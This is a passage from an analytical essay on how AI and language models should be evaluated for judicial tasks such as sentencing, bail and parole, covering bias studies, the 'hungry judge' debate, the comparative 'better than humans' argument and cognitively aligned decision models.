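The phrase "properly prompted" in the Haifa conclusion is a problem because a model's agreement with people can depend on how the question is worded. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared LLMs with human consensus on whether a legal text covers a given situation. Only the larger models that developers had trained to follow instructions showed some correlation with the human answers, and only for some wordings of the question. If researchers try several prompts and call the one that agrees best with the judges the proper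 one, they are partly fitting the model to the benchmark. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' answers to questions about reasonableness clustered far more tightly than people's, but this consistency doesn't rule out such fitting, because the answers may shift when the wording changes.

### Questions with more than one right answer

The algebra assumes that each case has a single right answer, which is doubtful for some questions. The law professor Eric Posner found a very high correlation between his grades for a Contracts exam and ChatGPT's. His larger study with professors from other law schools found high correlations in several subjects. But he says in University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that for probably every exam "there's a distribution of reasonable grades".

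Prison sentences may be similar. If any sentence from 18 to 30 months is reasonable for the robbery, a judge who gives 30 months has made no mistake, although her sentence is 6 months from the mean. Measuring error as distance from the mean would then treat reasonable disagreement as error, and a model would score better merely for staying close to the mean.

A fairer test is whether the model disagrees with people more than they disagree with one another. Posner's group made this kind of comparison and sometimes found that AI and human grades agreed almost as closely as two sets of grades by the same professor on the same exams. The parole pilot study *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* reports that the LLMs agreed with the human decisions in 56% to 68% of cases. Whether that is good depends on how contested the cases were. In Tomas's case, 14 of 20 judges would release him,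 so two judges chosen at random would agree with a probability of about 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Even a model that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a random judge only 70% of the time. A 60% agreement rate would therefore be respectable for cases like his but poor for obvious ones.

The pilot study also calls the models' tendency to favour rehabilitation a "bias". It is a bias relative to the judges' decisions. If the judges refuse parole too often, the models may be closer to the right answer.

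For some questions, the crowd's answer is right almost by definition. Courts often ask for the ordinary meaning of a word, which is roughly what most people take it to mean. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) discusses a study by Choi that asked people and LLMs questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the crowd's mean. GPT-4.1's was 19.7 points away, Claude Opus 4.1's 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 24.1. Closeness to the mean is a sensible measure of accuracy here, because it makes little sense to say that nearly everybody is wrong about what "sandwich" ordinarily means. In the formula, *m* equals *t* and the bias term disappears. This doesn't hold for questions such as the right sentence for rape, where the average answer can be wrong.

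### Checking decisions against what happened next

The outcome standard can reveal a bias that all the judges share. It suits bail decisions better than sentencing decisions. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and by law the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning algorithm to make this prediction and compared its choices with judges' decisions. In their simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or reduce the jail population by about 42% without increasing crime. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve such gains while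 lowering the share of black and Hispanic people in jail.

These figures are estimates because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, as with Tomas. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from decisions made by the system it is meant to improve.

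Ignoring the problem can make a bad algorithm look good. Suppose 100 young men have identical files, but 50 of them threaten witnesses in the courtroom. The judge jails those 50 and releases the others, 5 of whom commit crimes. An algorithm that learns only from the files and these outcomes will estimate a 10% risk for all young men with such files and may recommend releasing all 100. If half of the men who made threats would have committed a crime if released, the true rate for the whole group is 30%.

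Kleinberg and colleagues used several strategies to deal with this problem, including the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of another 100. Because of the random assignment, the two groups of 100 are alike on average. A researcher takes the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 released defendants, as many as the strict judge released. If 12 of them commit crimes and 15 of the strict judge's 80 do, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

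This comparison tests the algorithm together with the lenient judge, who had already jailed ten people after seeing them in person. It also can't evaluate a proposal to release defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail. To evaluate that, researchers have to make assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

The comparison is possible only because judges disagree. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, makes this point more generally, using a formal model and a study of résumé screening. An algorithm that learns from human decisions can remove human biases only if those decisions are noisy enough, even though noise makes individual decisions worse. Suppose recruiters wrongly believe that applicants without a degree are bad at a job. If they apply the belief inconsistently, a few such applicants get interviews and do well,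 and the algorithm can learn from them. If every recruiter rejects every such applicant, the data contain nothing to correct the mistake.

### What the bail data say about judges

According to *Man and Machine*, the judges in the bail study struggled especially with high-risk defendants. The stricter judges didn't concentrate their extra detentions on these defendants, so their strictness did not reliably improve safety.

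Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. It reduced crime more than the judges did, although it had learned only what they usually decided. This is the best evidence for the pooled-human standard. The researchers concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were information. Predicting the usual decision leaves out most of what happened to sway a judge on a particular day, which evidently was often misleading. Removing this noise produced a gain even if the judges shared a bias.

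Later research has given mixed results. *Man and Machine* reports that Rambachan (2024) made weaker assumptions about what judges care about and still found that replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's helped where the judges made systematic mistakes. It also describes a comparison between judges' decisions and the recommendations of the PSA, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The judges could release a defendant without payment or require a small or large cash bond. The PSA's recommendations had higher rates of misclassification and false alarms than the judges' decisions, and were unnecessarily harsh. An algorithm's advantage over judges on one court's data therefore doesn't mean that every risk score will outperform them.

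People without any training can predict reoffending almost as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The two results can be compared because both were checked against whether the defendants reoffended, and neither is very good.

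### What outcomes leave out

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care about more than the overall crime rate, such as racial inequality or particular kinds of crime. Researchers can measure these too, as this study did. But some aims of a decision have no outcome that researchers can measure afterward, and these aims matter more in sentencing than in bail.

Desert is the idea that a punishment should fit what the offender did. No later event can show whether a robber deserved 24 months or 36. If sentences were judged only by whether he committed another crime outside prison, the best sentence for every robber would be life. Adding the cost of prison to the calculation avoids that result but still leaves out what he deserves.

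The outcome standard also leaves out equal treatment. Suppose two men play equal parts in a burglary. A model correctly predicts that one has a 40% chance of committing another crime and the other a 10% chance, mostly because the first is younger and has no job. The outcome standard favours giving the first man a longer sentence for the same crime, which many people would call unfair even if the predictions were perfect. Similarly, the estimate from Israel that early release reduced returns to prison doesn't show which prisoners had served as long as they deserved.

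Mercy is even harder to measure. *The Compassionate Computer* distinguishes "justice mercy", such as a shorter sentence for someone who would suffer unusually in prison, from "pure mercy", which departs from justice and is unpredictable. It argues that programmers could write justice mercy into an algorithm as a rule to the extent that it reduces to proportionality, but that pure mercy could come mainly from an algorithm that learns from examples. With either approach, no later event shows whether the mercy was appropriate.

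For aims like these, researchers have to return to human judgment. In the car accident experiment, the law supplied a right answer for scoring judges and LLMs, but it rarely determines the exact length of a sentence. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* argues that nobody can say whether a change in sentencing is an improvement without knowing the ideal it should move toward.

### Asking for a fact and asking for a judgment

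A further problem with asking people for their judgment is that their answers depend on the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested the apparently harmless shortcut of asking people about facts instead of asking whether a rule was broken. For example, a school that wants software to enforce a rule against unhealthy lunches might ask people whether each lunch in a set of photographs is high in sugar, and then program the software to treat every such lunch as a violation. Logically, asking them directly whether each lunch breaks the rule should give the same result.

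The researchers wrote four simple rules covering office or school clothes, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content. For each rule they collected 2,000 photographs or texts. Twenty online workers said whether each item had the features, without seeing the rule. Another twenty read the rule and said whether each item broke it.

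People were less likely to find a violation when they judged the rule directly. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the two conditions by about 10 percentage points on average for clothes and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The gap was widest for borderline items. Among the meals on which people often disagreed, 63% received significantly different answers in the two conditions.

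Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. One was that people who judged the features didn't know what standard to apply, since a skirt can be short for an office and ordinary at a party. But the gap remained when the researchers told another group what the features were for, without giving them the rule. It also remained whether participants gave their verdict before or after identifying the features. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether someone broke a rule, because a wrong accusation may harm that person and a wrong description usually doesn't.

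AI models trained on the factual answers also found more violations than people did when applying the rule themselves. Training on those answers reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. Balagopalan and colleagues note that courts do something similar when they use predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend to help decide bail or a sentence.

They treat the direct judgments as arguably the correct ones, because such a system is meant to reproduce the judgments people make. This standard also relies on pooled human judgments, and someone could dispute it. The person who wrote the school's rule might want staff to enforce it strictly, and regard the benefit of the doubt as a shared bias towards leniency. Or she might have worded the rule strictly because she expected staff to overlook borderline lunches. The labels don't show which she intended, but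 they do show that people's decisions change with the question they are asked, so a benchmark needs to include the exact question used to collect its labels.

The same concern applies to the Haifa benchmark, because the retired judges sentenced fictional offenders and a mistake would harm nobody. If people judge more cautiously when a wrong answer can hurt someone, the judges' average sentence might have been lower if real defendants had gone to prison.

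## The argument that an AI need only do better than the humans it replaces

A court doesn't need to know the right sentence for every robbery to ask whether an AI system would be an improvement on its judges. Many people who favour AI in courts rely on this comparison alone. They seldom set their argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Extraneous factors sway human decision-makers.
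2. Extraneous factors sway the AI system less.
3. The right comparison is between the AI system and the humans who would otherwise decide.
4. So using the AI system is acceptable.

Suppose a parole board wrongly refuses 100 prisoners a year and an AI system would wrongly refuse 60. A court that rejects the system because 60 mistakes are too many wrongly keeps 40 more people in prison each year than the system would. Anyone who holds AI to a higher standard than the board has to justify those extra refusals to the prisoners affected.

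### How hungry judges became an argument for algorithms

Jennifer Doleac's remark about hungry judges and football comes from a 2017 blog post, "Let Computers Be the Judge". The parole study was already famous by then. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the paper's editor at the journal, had described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* the same year the study came out.

Chatziathanasiou later found references to hungry judges in law articles, policy papers and opinion pieces about AI, and he calls the hungry judges part of an "AI lore". He thinks lawyers accepted the study easily because it came from a prestigious journal, had the backing of the best-known researcher on cognitive bias and agreed with what people already believed. Few lawyers learn to ask whether an effect is implausibly large.

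These findings are still cited despite the criticism. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) opens with the fall in favorable rulings from 65% to nearly zero in the Israeli courts. It also repeats the original estimate that asylum judges granted 6.55% fewer applications on hotter days, and mentions no objection to either finding.

Chatziathanasiou mainly objects that weak evidence leads people to misdescribe the problem and so choose the wrong remedy. Feeding judges might help if they refuse parole because they are hungry, but if prisoners heard later do worse because they have no lawyers, the remedy is to provide lawyers. He uses the term "problem gerrymandering" for selecting the facts that define a problem to fit a favoured solution. He says that if Israeli lawmakers had handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the study, they would have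 created new risks without fixing an existing problem.

The exaggeration also distorts the comparison with AI. An AI system whose release rate differs by 20 percentage points between otherwise identical prisoners from rich and poor districts would look better than a judge whose rate falls by 60 points before lunch, but worse than one whose rate falls by 10.

Chatziathanasiou's other objection is that making the courts look worse than they are damages public trust, which judges need in order to stay independent. He reports that far-right populists in Germany have used the hungry judge effect to demand harsher sentences for criminals and a "diet" for judges, meaning less money. This shows that politicians can exploit the study, but not that anyone trusts the courts less because of it. The objection also depends on the study being wrong, because the public ought to know if judges really do refuse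 parole out of hunger.

In 2022 he concluded that there is no hungry judge effect. That conclusion is now too strong, because missing lawyers and time management don't fully explain the smaller drop that Meier and colleagues reported in 2025.

His advice to policymakers holds up better. He suggested that lawmakers should rely on a finding only once other researchers have consolidated it, for example by replicating it, but the new data come from the same courts and partly from the same researchers. Meier and colleagues also cite a study by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants, the reverse of the Israeli pattern. And they propose requiring judges to take breaks, a much simpler remedy than AI.

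None of this refutes the charge that extraneous factors sway judges. The large differences between judges in the same court are enough to support it, and Chatziathanasiou accepts that human bias might be a valid argument for automated decision aids.

### What sways an AI system

An LLM does not get hungry, so Tomas's file gets the same treatment before and after lunch. But other extraneous factors may still affect it, and the comparative argument requires that such factors as a whole sway the AI system less than they sway judges. The best evidence for this is that GPT-4o ignored the sympathetic portrayal that moved federal judges by 45 points, though that was one factor in one appeal.

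Liu tested other factors on five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. Each scenario came in versions that differed in one detail, and Liu ran each version ten times per model. Two scenarios tested the *virtuous victim effect*, people's tendency to rate someone as more moral after something bad has happened to her. In the first, a student called Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions. Three more scenarios tested *halo effects*, in which one impressive trait influences people's judgment of something unrelated. Liu compared the models' answers with results from earlier research on people:

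| Detail that changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| The classmate breaks Lucia's iPad | Her moral rating rises by 0.5 points out of 9 | It rises by 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The company that discriminated against staff is prestigious | It pays 3 times as much | It pays 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| The person who stole from patients is a doctor, not a receptionist | The sentence is 8 months longer | Between 3 months shorter and 13 months longer |
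| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | A death sentence becomes 1.5 points likelier on a 10-point scale | It becomes 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The models were at least as sensitive as people to Lucia's bad luck but less sensitive to the witness's university. If these results are right, replacing people with an LLM would reduce one bias and increase another.

The results are rough, though, because a model's answers varied widely from run to run. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anything from $20 million to $325 million, with an average of $24.3 million against the ordinary company and $74.5 million against the prestigious one. The $325 million award must have been against the prestigious company, because it alone would have raised an average of ten awards to at least $32.5 million. The other nine awards against that company average about $47 million, which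 is 1.9 times the ordinary company's average instead of 3 times. That one award made Gemini look as biased as people instead of much less biased.

The results for people also come from different studies with different cases, so the comparison is indirect. Some of the supposedly extraneous details may be relevant. A doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust than a receptionist who does the same, and a court may have good reason to make a richer company pay more.

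The second victim scenario was about sexual assault. In an earlier experiment, people rated the victim as less moral if she had consented at first and then asked to stop. Liu reports that the models did not. But only the two versions of ChatGPT gave usable answers to both versions of the scenario, and they gave the victim the top score of 9 each time, so the scale may have hidden a difference.

*LLMs on Trial* describes a much larger test, in which researchers changed one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments to produce 177,100 versions. The 65 kinds of detail included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court had broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out crimes for which a detail could legitimately affect the sentence, such as the defendant's occupation in a case about taking bribes. They then asked 16 LLMs to pass sentence.

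Changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of the judgments on average. Some of this was noise, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question. To separate bias from noise, the researchers looked for details that consistently pushed sentences in one direction. They made 96 comparisons per model at a 10% significance threshold, so about ten would have looked significant by chance. Of the 15 models they tested at the least random setting, 14 had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth affected the sentences given by 10 of the 13 models for which they reported it, and the victim's age affected those given by only one.

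*LLMs on Trial* reports biases in language models that often matched those that earlier studies had found in people. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women usually got shorter sentences, and where household registration mattered, people registered as rural residents tended to get longer ones. The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones also tended to be the most biased. This correlation comes from a small number of models, but it is a problem for the comparative argument, because developers who train a model to agree more closely with judges may also be training it to share their prejudices.

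The models in this test were poor substitutes for judges. Most were small or medium-sized, and their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, usually because they were too harsh. Stronger models might do better, although a DeepSeek model trained to reason did not have significantly fewer problems than the others.

We also can't tell from the test whether extraneous factors sway LLMs more or less than they sway judges, because no judge sentenced the altered files. Researchers could find out by giving the same altered files to both. Until they do this for many factors, the claim that AI is swayed less is plausible for some, such as the time of day, and uncertain for most.

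### One contract and five advisers

Suppose a woman has agreed to sell a machine to one buyer when another offers her much more. She could break the contract, compensate the first buyer in full and still be better off. Economists call this an *efficient breach*. In *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment in which he and Matthew Krzus asked five AI systems for advice on such choices and collected 158,388 decisions. Rizner works for Filevine, a legal technology company.

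Every system correctly calculated that breaking the contract would become profitable at about $2,001, but they gave very different advice. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time.

The split resembles an old legal disagreement about contracts. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberately breaking a contract wrongs the other person in a way that money can't put right. Rizner suggests that the systems differ in the values their developers built in, since all of them got the arithmetic right.

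The seller's reasons for keeping her promise do not depend on which company's software her lawyer uses, so under the definition used for judges, the choice of AI system is an extraneous factor. A gap of 96 points is about as wide as the one between the two asylum judges, one of whom granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants and the other to 90%. Anyone who cites the differences between judges as a reason to use AI should also count the differences between AI systems.

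A court that used a single system would remove this variation among its own cases, but the variation would return between courts that bought different systems, and whenever a developer replaced one model with another. The systems in Rizner's experiment date from 2025, and their successors may give different advice.

Small changes to the instructions also mattered. Telling a system to act as the client's attorney raised the share of breach recommendations by 24.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's share didn't change, but it was already 100% and couldn't rise, so this isn't good evidence that GPT-5 was harder to sway.

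The systems were also 8.9 points more willing, on average, to recommend breach if the contract set a sum that whoever broke it had to pay. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had found the same tendency in people. It's debatable whether this is a bias, because the clause may show that both sides had planned for a breach and agreed on a price.

Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which model and instructions they used, check important advice against several systems, and consider naming a "model of record" in the contract. These precautions are sensible, but they don't settle whether a promise is more than an option to pay. Pruss and Allen (2025) similarly argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that when judges use LLMs to find the ordinary meaning of legal words, someone still has to make discretionary choices, because deciding what a legal term means and how it applies involves value judgments.

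### The charge of a double standard

Critics of AI in courts often answer the comparative argument by demanding more of a machine than of a judge. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object to this double standard as it applies to transparency rather than error. Many people think some AI systems are unfit to make important decisions because nobody can fully explain how they reach them. Zerilli and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an "unrealistically high standard", possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. They argue that if ordinary reasons are enough to explain a judge's decision, they should be enough to explain an algorithm's.

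Some experimental evidence supports this diagnosis. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reported on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand human decision-making better than they understand algorithms. The researchers also point out that judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. If they are right, part of the demand for explainable AI comes from an illusion. But people can want the right thing for a bad reason, so the demand could still be justified.

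Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives the argument two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to think they should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise. One reason to doubt it is that human decision-makers such as judges may also be too opaque, just as two bridges that are equally likely to collapse may both need repair. AI systems may also be easier to improve than judges.

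In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard of transparency. They give two arguments for it and identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, gives a different reason for treating judges and AI systems differently. People who justify a decision often adjust their later thoughts and actions to fit the reasons they gave, and AI systems don't. If a judge writes that she refused Tomas because his offer of a rehabilitation place was out of date, she will feel some pressure to treat the next outdated offer the same way. This advantage of human reason-giving is limited, because the judges in the war crimes appeal also wrote reasons, and the defendant's character still seems to have influenced them.

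It is easier to justify holding AI to a stricter standard of evidence than to a stricter standard of performance. Before an AI system decides any real cases, a court can test it on thousands of altered files and refuse to buy it if the results are bad, which isn't possible with a judge. So it is reasonable to demand better proof from the developer than courts have ever had about their judges. But once there is good proof that the system would make 60 mistakes where the judges make 100, it is hard to defend rejecting it for making any mistakes at all.

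It is also unclear which humans the AI should be compared with. A court rarely has to choose between an AI system and its judges as they are now. American sentencing guidelines narrowed the differences between judges in the years after they took effect, and a panel of three judges is more consistent than one judge. If such a reform would cut the board's mistakes from 100 to 50 at a similar cost, the AI system that makes 60 is the worse choice, even though it makes fewer than the board does now.

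In practice, AI systems usually advise judges rather than replace them. Peluso Lopes discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after COMPAS rated him as high risk. Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to an individual sentence. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal because the score was only one of several factors in the sentence. But once a judge has seen a score, nobody can tell how much it influenced her.

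*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for information themselves. A judge may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. Peluso Lopes reports that this is more likely when people are busy, even if they don't trust the system much. Chatziathanasiou cites research by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača that found warnings had very little effect.

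In bail cases, judges were more likely to set a risk score aside and impose stricter conditions if the defendant was black. An algorithm that is fair on its own could therefore become unfair once judges decide when to follow it. The useful comparison is between judges working alone and judges working with the system. According to the blog post *Judges as Referees*, Doleac and Megan Stevenson later examined how judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they received risk scores.

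### The same mistake in every case

Counting mistakes also leaves out whether they repeat. Take 1,000 prisoners who all deserve release. Suppose each judge wrongly refuses one in ten at random, so 100 stay in prison, and the AI system wrongly refuses 60 because it misreads something in their files. Now let everybody who was refused apply again, to a different judge or to the same AI system. About 10 prisoners will meet a second mistake by a judge. The AI system will refuse the same 60 again. After *k* hearings, the expected number still in prison is

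judges: 1,000 × 0.1ᵏ  AI system: 60

The system makes fewer mistakes at the first hearing, but after the second it has kept six times as many people in prison.

This depends on the judges' mistakes being independent, and often they aren't. If half of the 100 refusals came from a bias that every judge shares, those 50 prisoners would be refused again. About three others would be refused again by chance, for a total of about 53, not much better than the AI system's 60. Repeated error is therefore a strong objection to replacing judges whose mistakes are mostly random, but a weaker objection to replacing judges who share a bias.

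The objection is also weaker if a human judge hears the appeals. She wouldn't misread the 60 prisoners' files in the same way as the model, though automation bias might lead her to trust its decision. An appeal to the same model, or to another developer's model that has learned the same mistake, would protect the prisoners much less.

A repeated mistake can be easier to correct. If the developer finds out why the system misreads the 60 files, one correction fixes all of them, and the court can look for everyone the mistake affected. No single correction could fix the mistakes that a hundred judges make on bad days. But somebody has to notice the pattern first. Peluso Lopes gives the example of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. Because of its faulty data, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted over 900 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, between 1999 and 2015. Horizon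 was ordinary software, and people decided to prosecute. Still, a judge who saw only one of these cases would have had little chance of noticing that the same fault lay behind hundreds of others.

### When doing better is not enough

Even if extraneous factors sway an AI system less than they sway the judges, and the judges are the right comparison, it doesn't follow that using the system is acceptable. A system that refused parole to everybody would be unaffected by the time of day, the weather and the defendant's face, but it would also ignore every good reason for release. The argument also needs the premise that the system does no worse in other respects.

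Making fewer mistakes overall is not enough either, because an AI system can still make more mistakes about some people. Suppose the judges' 100 mistakes fall equally on two groups of prisoners, 50 on each. The AI system makes only 60, but 55 of them fall on the first group and 5 on the second. Members of the first group are worse off, and could reasonably object to a reform that helps other people at their expense. Uneven errors were common in *LLMs on Trial*, where 14 of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for some kinds of case than for others.

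People also have to decide what counts as a mistake. Caleb Watney argued for AI in the courts in *It's time for our justice system to embrace artificial intelligence* (Brookings, 2017), but conceded that policymakers would have to choose between competing goals, such as reducing crime and reducing the number of people in jail. A system that does better than judges at one goal may do worse at the other. The board that thinks it wrongly refuses 100 prisoners has already made a choice between such goals.

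A prisoner may also care about how the decision was made. Peluso Lopes draws on decades of research by Tom Tyler and others, who found that people are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. They want to tell their side of the story, to be treated with respect, and to face a neutral authority that is trying to be fair to them. In laboratory experiments, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people judged a procedure fairer when they had more chance to present their case, whatever the result.

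This research gives a court a reason to prefer a judge who listens over an AI system that only reads files, even if the system makes fewer mistakes. But it is about what people accept, and people can accept bad decisions made by a polite judge. It also matters how much actual judges listen. The Israeli judges spent about six minutes on each prisoner, so replacing them with an AI system would not take away much of a hearing.

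## The argument that an AI should decide in the way humans do

A prisoner may care how a parole decision comes about as well as what it is, and some researchers think AI systems should meet a similar demand. On this view, human-likeness of process is a standard in its own right. An AI system should reason as people do even if some other method would reach equally good verdicts. The case for this has three premises:

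1. People find it easier to predict, contest and correct reasoning that resembles their own.
2. A system that matches human verdicts on familiar cases may depart from them on new ones, unless it also reasons as people do.
3. For some decisions, a person has a right to a decision-maker who understands the reasons for them.

There is something in each premise, but none of them leads straight to the conclusion that an AI should think like a human.

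### Reasoning that people can follow

Suppose an AI system refuses Tomas parole because it gives more weight to his earlier prison term than to his place on the rehabilitation programme. His lawyer can respond by showing that the earlier offence was minor or that the programme has a good record. Now suppose the system refuses him because his file resembles, on a combination of 400 measurements, the files of men who returned to prison. Even if this method predicts reoffending just as well, his lawyer would have very little to argue against.

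Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers need better methods for building systems that reason like their users, which they call *cognitive alignment*. A cognitively aligned system reasons as its user would with enough time and information, and it tells her truthfully how it reasoned. They argue that some people and institutions may refuse to let any other kind of system decide for them when the stakes are high, but they don't claim that cognitively aligned systems are always best.

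Much of the evidence cited for this argument is about trust. In one study, dermatologists trusted a system for diagnosing skin cancer more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. In another, experts in military medicine were more willing to hand decisions to systems they thought decided as they would.

But people may also trust a system because it makes the same mistakes they do. A dermatologist who tends to overlook one rare kind of tumour would see nothing wrong with a system that overlooks it too. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether people understand an explanation better when the reasoning is familiar, although it seems likely.

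### A survey about kidneys and parole

To find out whether people want AI to think like them, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded eight who took an unusually short or long time. The rest read descriptions of three types of AI:

| Type | Does it explain itself accurately? | How does it reason? |
|---|---|---|
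| Process-Hidden | No | Nobody can tell |
| Machine-Reasoning | Yes | In a way that can feel foreign and is very different from the participant's own |
| Human-Reasoning | Yes | In a way that mirrors how a "thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem |

The researchers told participants to assume that all three types were equally accurate. Of the participants, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the Human-Reasoning type. Participants then chose a type for each of 16 uses. A clear majority preferred Human-Reasoning AI for five of these, including advice on a moral dilemma, allocating scarce medical treatment, and deciding whether the participant should get bail or parole. Participants leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for finding software errors, comparing investment risks and flagging credit card fraud.

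Participants also imagined running a hospital that uses AI to choose which patient gets a kidney when it is short of staff. They answered similar questions about a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash. Most called accuracy essential. Over a quarter said it was essential that the AI decide as they would if they had enough time and information, and about a quarter more called this very desirable.

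Finally, participants ranked six systems for each of these two uses. Their favourite reasoned like a human, was easy to understand and let them change its reasoning. Their second choice also reasoned like a human and could be understood, but they could not change its reasoning. Their third choice could be both understood and changed, but it did not reason like a human. This suggests that people want human-like reasoning for reasons beyond clarity and control.

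The wording of the questions weakens this evidence. Participants read that the human-like systems reasoned in the way "you would want" to decide with enough time and information, and that the others reasoned very differently. Few people would choose a system after reading that it didn't reason the way they wanted. The researchers also defined accuracy in these rankings as agreement with the decisions the participant would make in ideal conditions. We therefore can't tell what participants would have chosen if the unfamiliar reasoning had been right more often than they were.

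Participants also rated how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI, on what the researchers treat as a scale from 0 to 5. Human-likeness mattered more when the stakes were high. The rating for deciding as the participant would want was 0.37 higher than when the stakes were low, but the increase was larger for a clear explanation (0.80), correcting biases (0.76) and accuracy (0.65).

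Another problem is whose reasoning the AI should resemble. The parole question was worded in terms of "your eligibility", which put participants in the prisoner's place, while the kidney question put them in charge of the hospital. A judge may well want a system that reasons as she does, but a prisoner she would refuse may prefer one that doesn't. Judges in the same court also differ widely, so a system can't reason like all of them.

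### Learning a person's rules from her choices

The premise about new cases is easiest to see with an example. Imagine a doctor who chooses between kidney patients by giving each one points. A patient gets 3 points for having any dependents, however many, and 1 point for every five years of life the transplant would add. A computer program learns from her past choices, but none of the patients in them had more than one dependent. The program concludes that she gives 3 points for *each* dependent. It reproduces every choice she has made. Then two new patients arrive:

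| Patient | Doctor's points | Program's points |
|---|---|---|
| Four dependents, 10 years gained | 3 + 2 = 5 | 12 + 2 = 14 |
| One dependent, 25 years gained | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

The doctor would give the kidney to the patient with one dependent, and the program would give it to the patient with four.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to prevent this kind of mistake by designing a model around the shortcuts that people say they use. The model first applies an "editing rule" to each fact about a patient, which may ignore the fact, count it only above some threshold, or make each extra unit count for less. Then it adds up the results and compares the two patients:

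P(choose A over B) = σ(Σ *h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) − Σ *h*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ))

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two patients' values for fact *i*, such as the number of dependents, and *h*ᵢ is the editing rule for that fact. The function σ turns the difference in points into a probability, which is 50% when the patients have equal points. The program learns each *h*ᵢ from one person's choices. In a fuller version of the model, the rule for one fact can depend on another fact.

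Cousins and colleagues applied the model to data from two earlier studies, in which 15 and 40 people had repeatedly chosen which of two patients should get a kidney. In the model of one participant's choices, dependents and alcohol mattered most and past crimes hardly mattered. Having one dependent instead of none made a much larger difference than having two instead of one. Years of life gained counted only if the patient had no dependents. A patient could argue with a rule like this, for example by asking why the years a father would gain should not count.

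In both studies, Cousins and colleagues' model predicted 90% of the choices that it had not learned from. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives every additional dependent the same weight, predicted 90% in one study and 89% in the other. They can fairly say that their more readable model is no less accurate. But accurate predictions can't show that the model has found the rules a person really uses, since a model with quite different rules predicts that person's choices almost as well.

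The researchers could check the rules the model inferred only for five simulated decision-makers, whose rules they had written. For these, the model recovered details such as a bonus for patients who had waited more than six years. It also predicted their choices better than logistic regression did (89% versus 85%). But the test cases resembled the model's training cases, so the results don't show how well it would predict choices about a new kind of patient.

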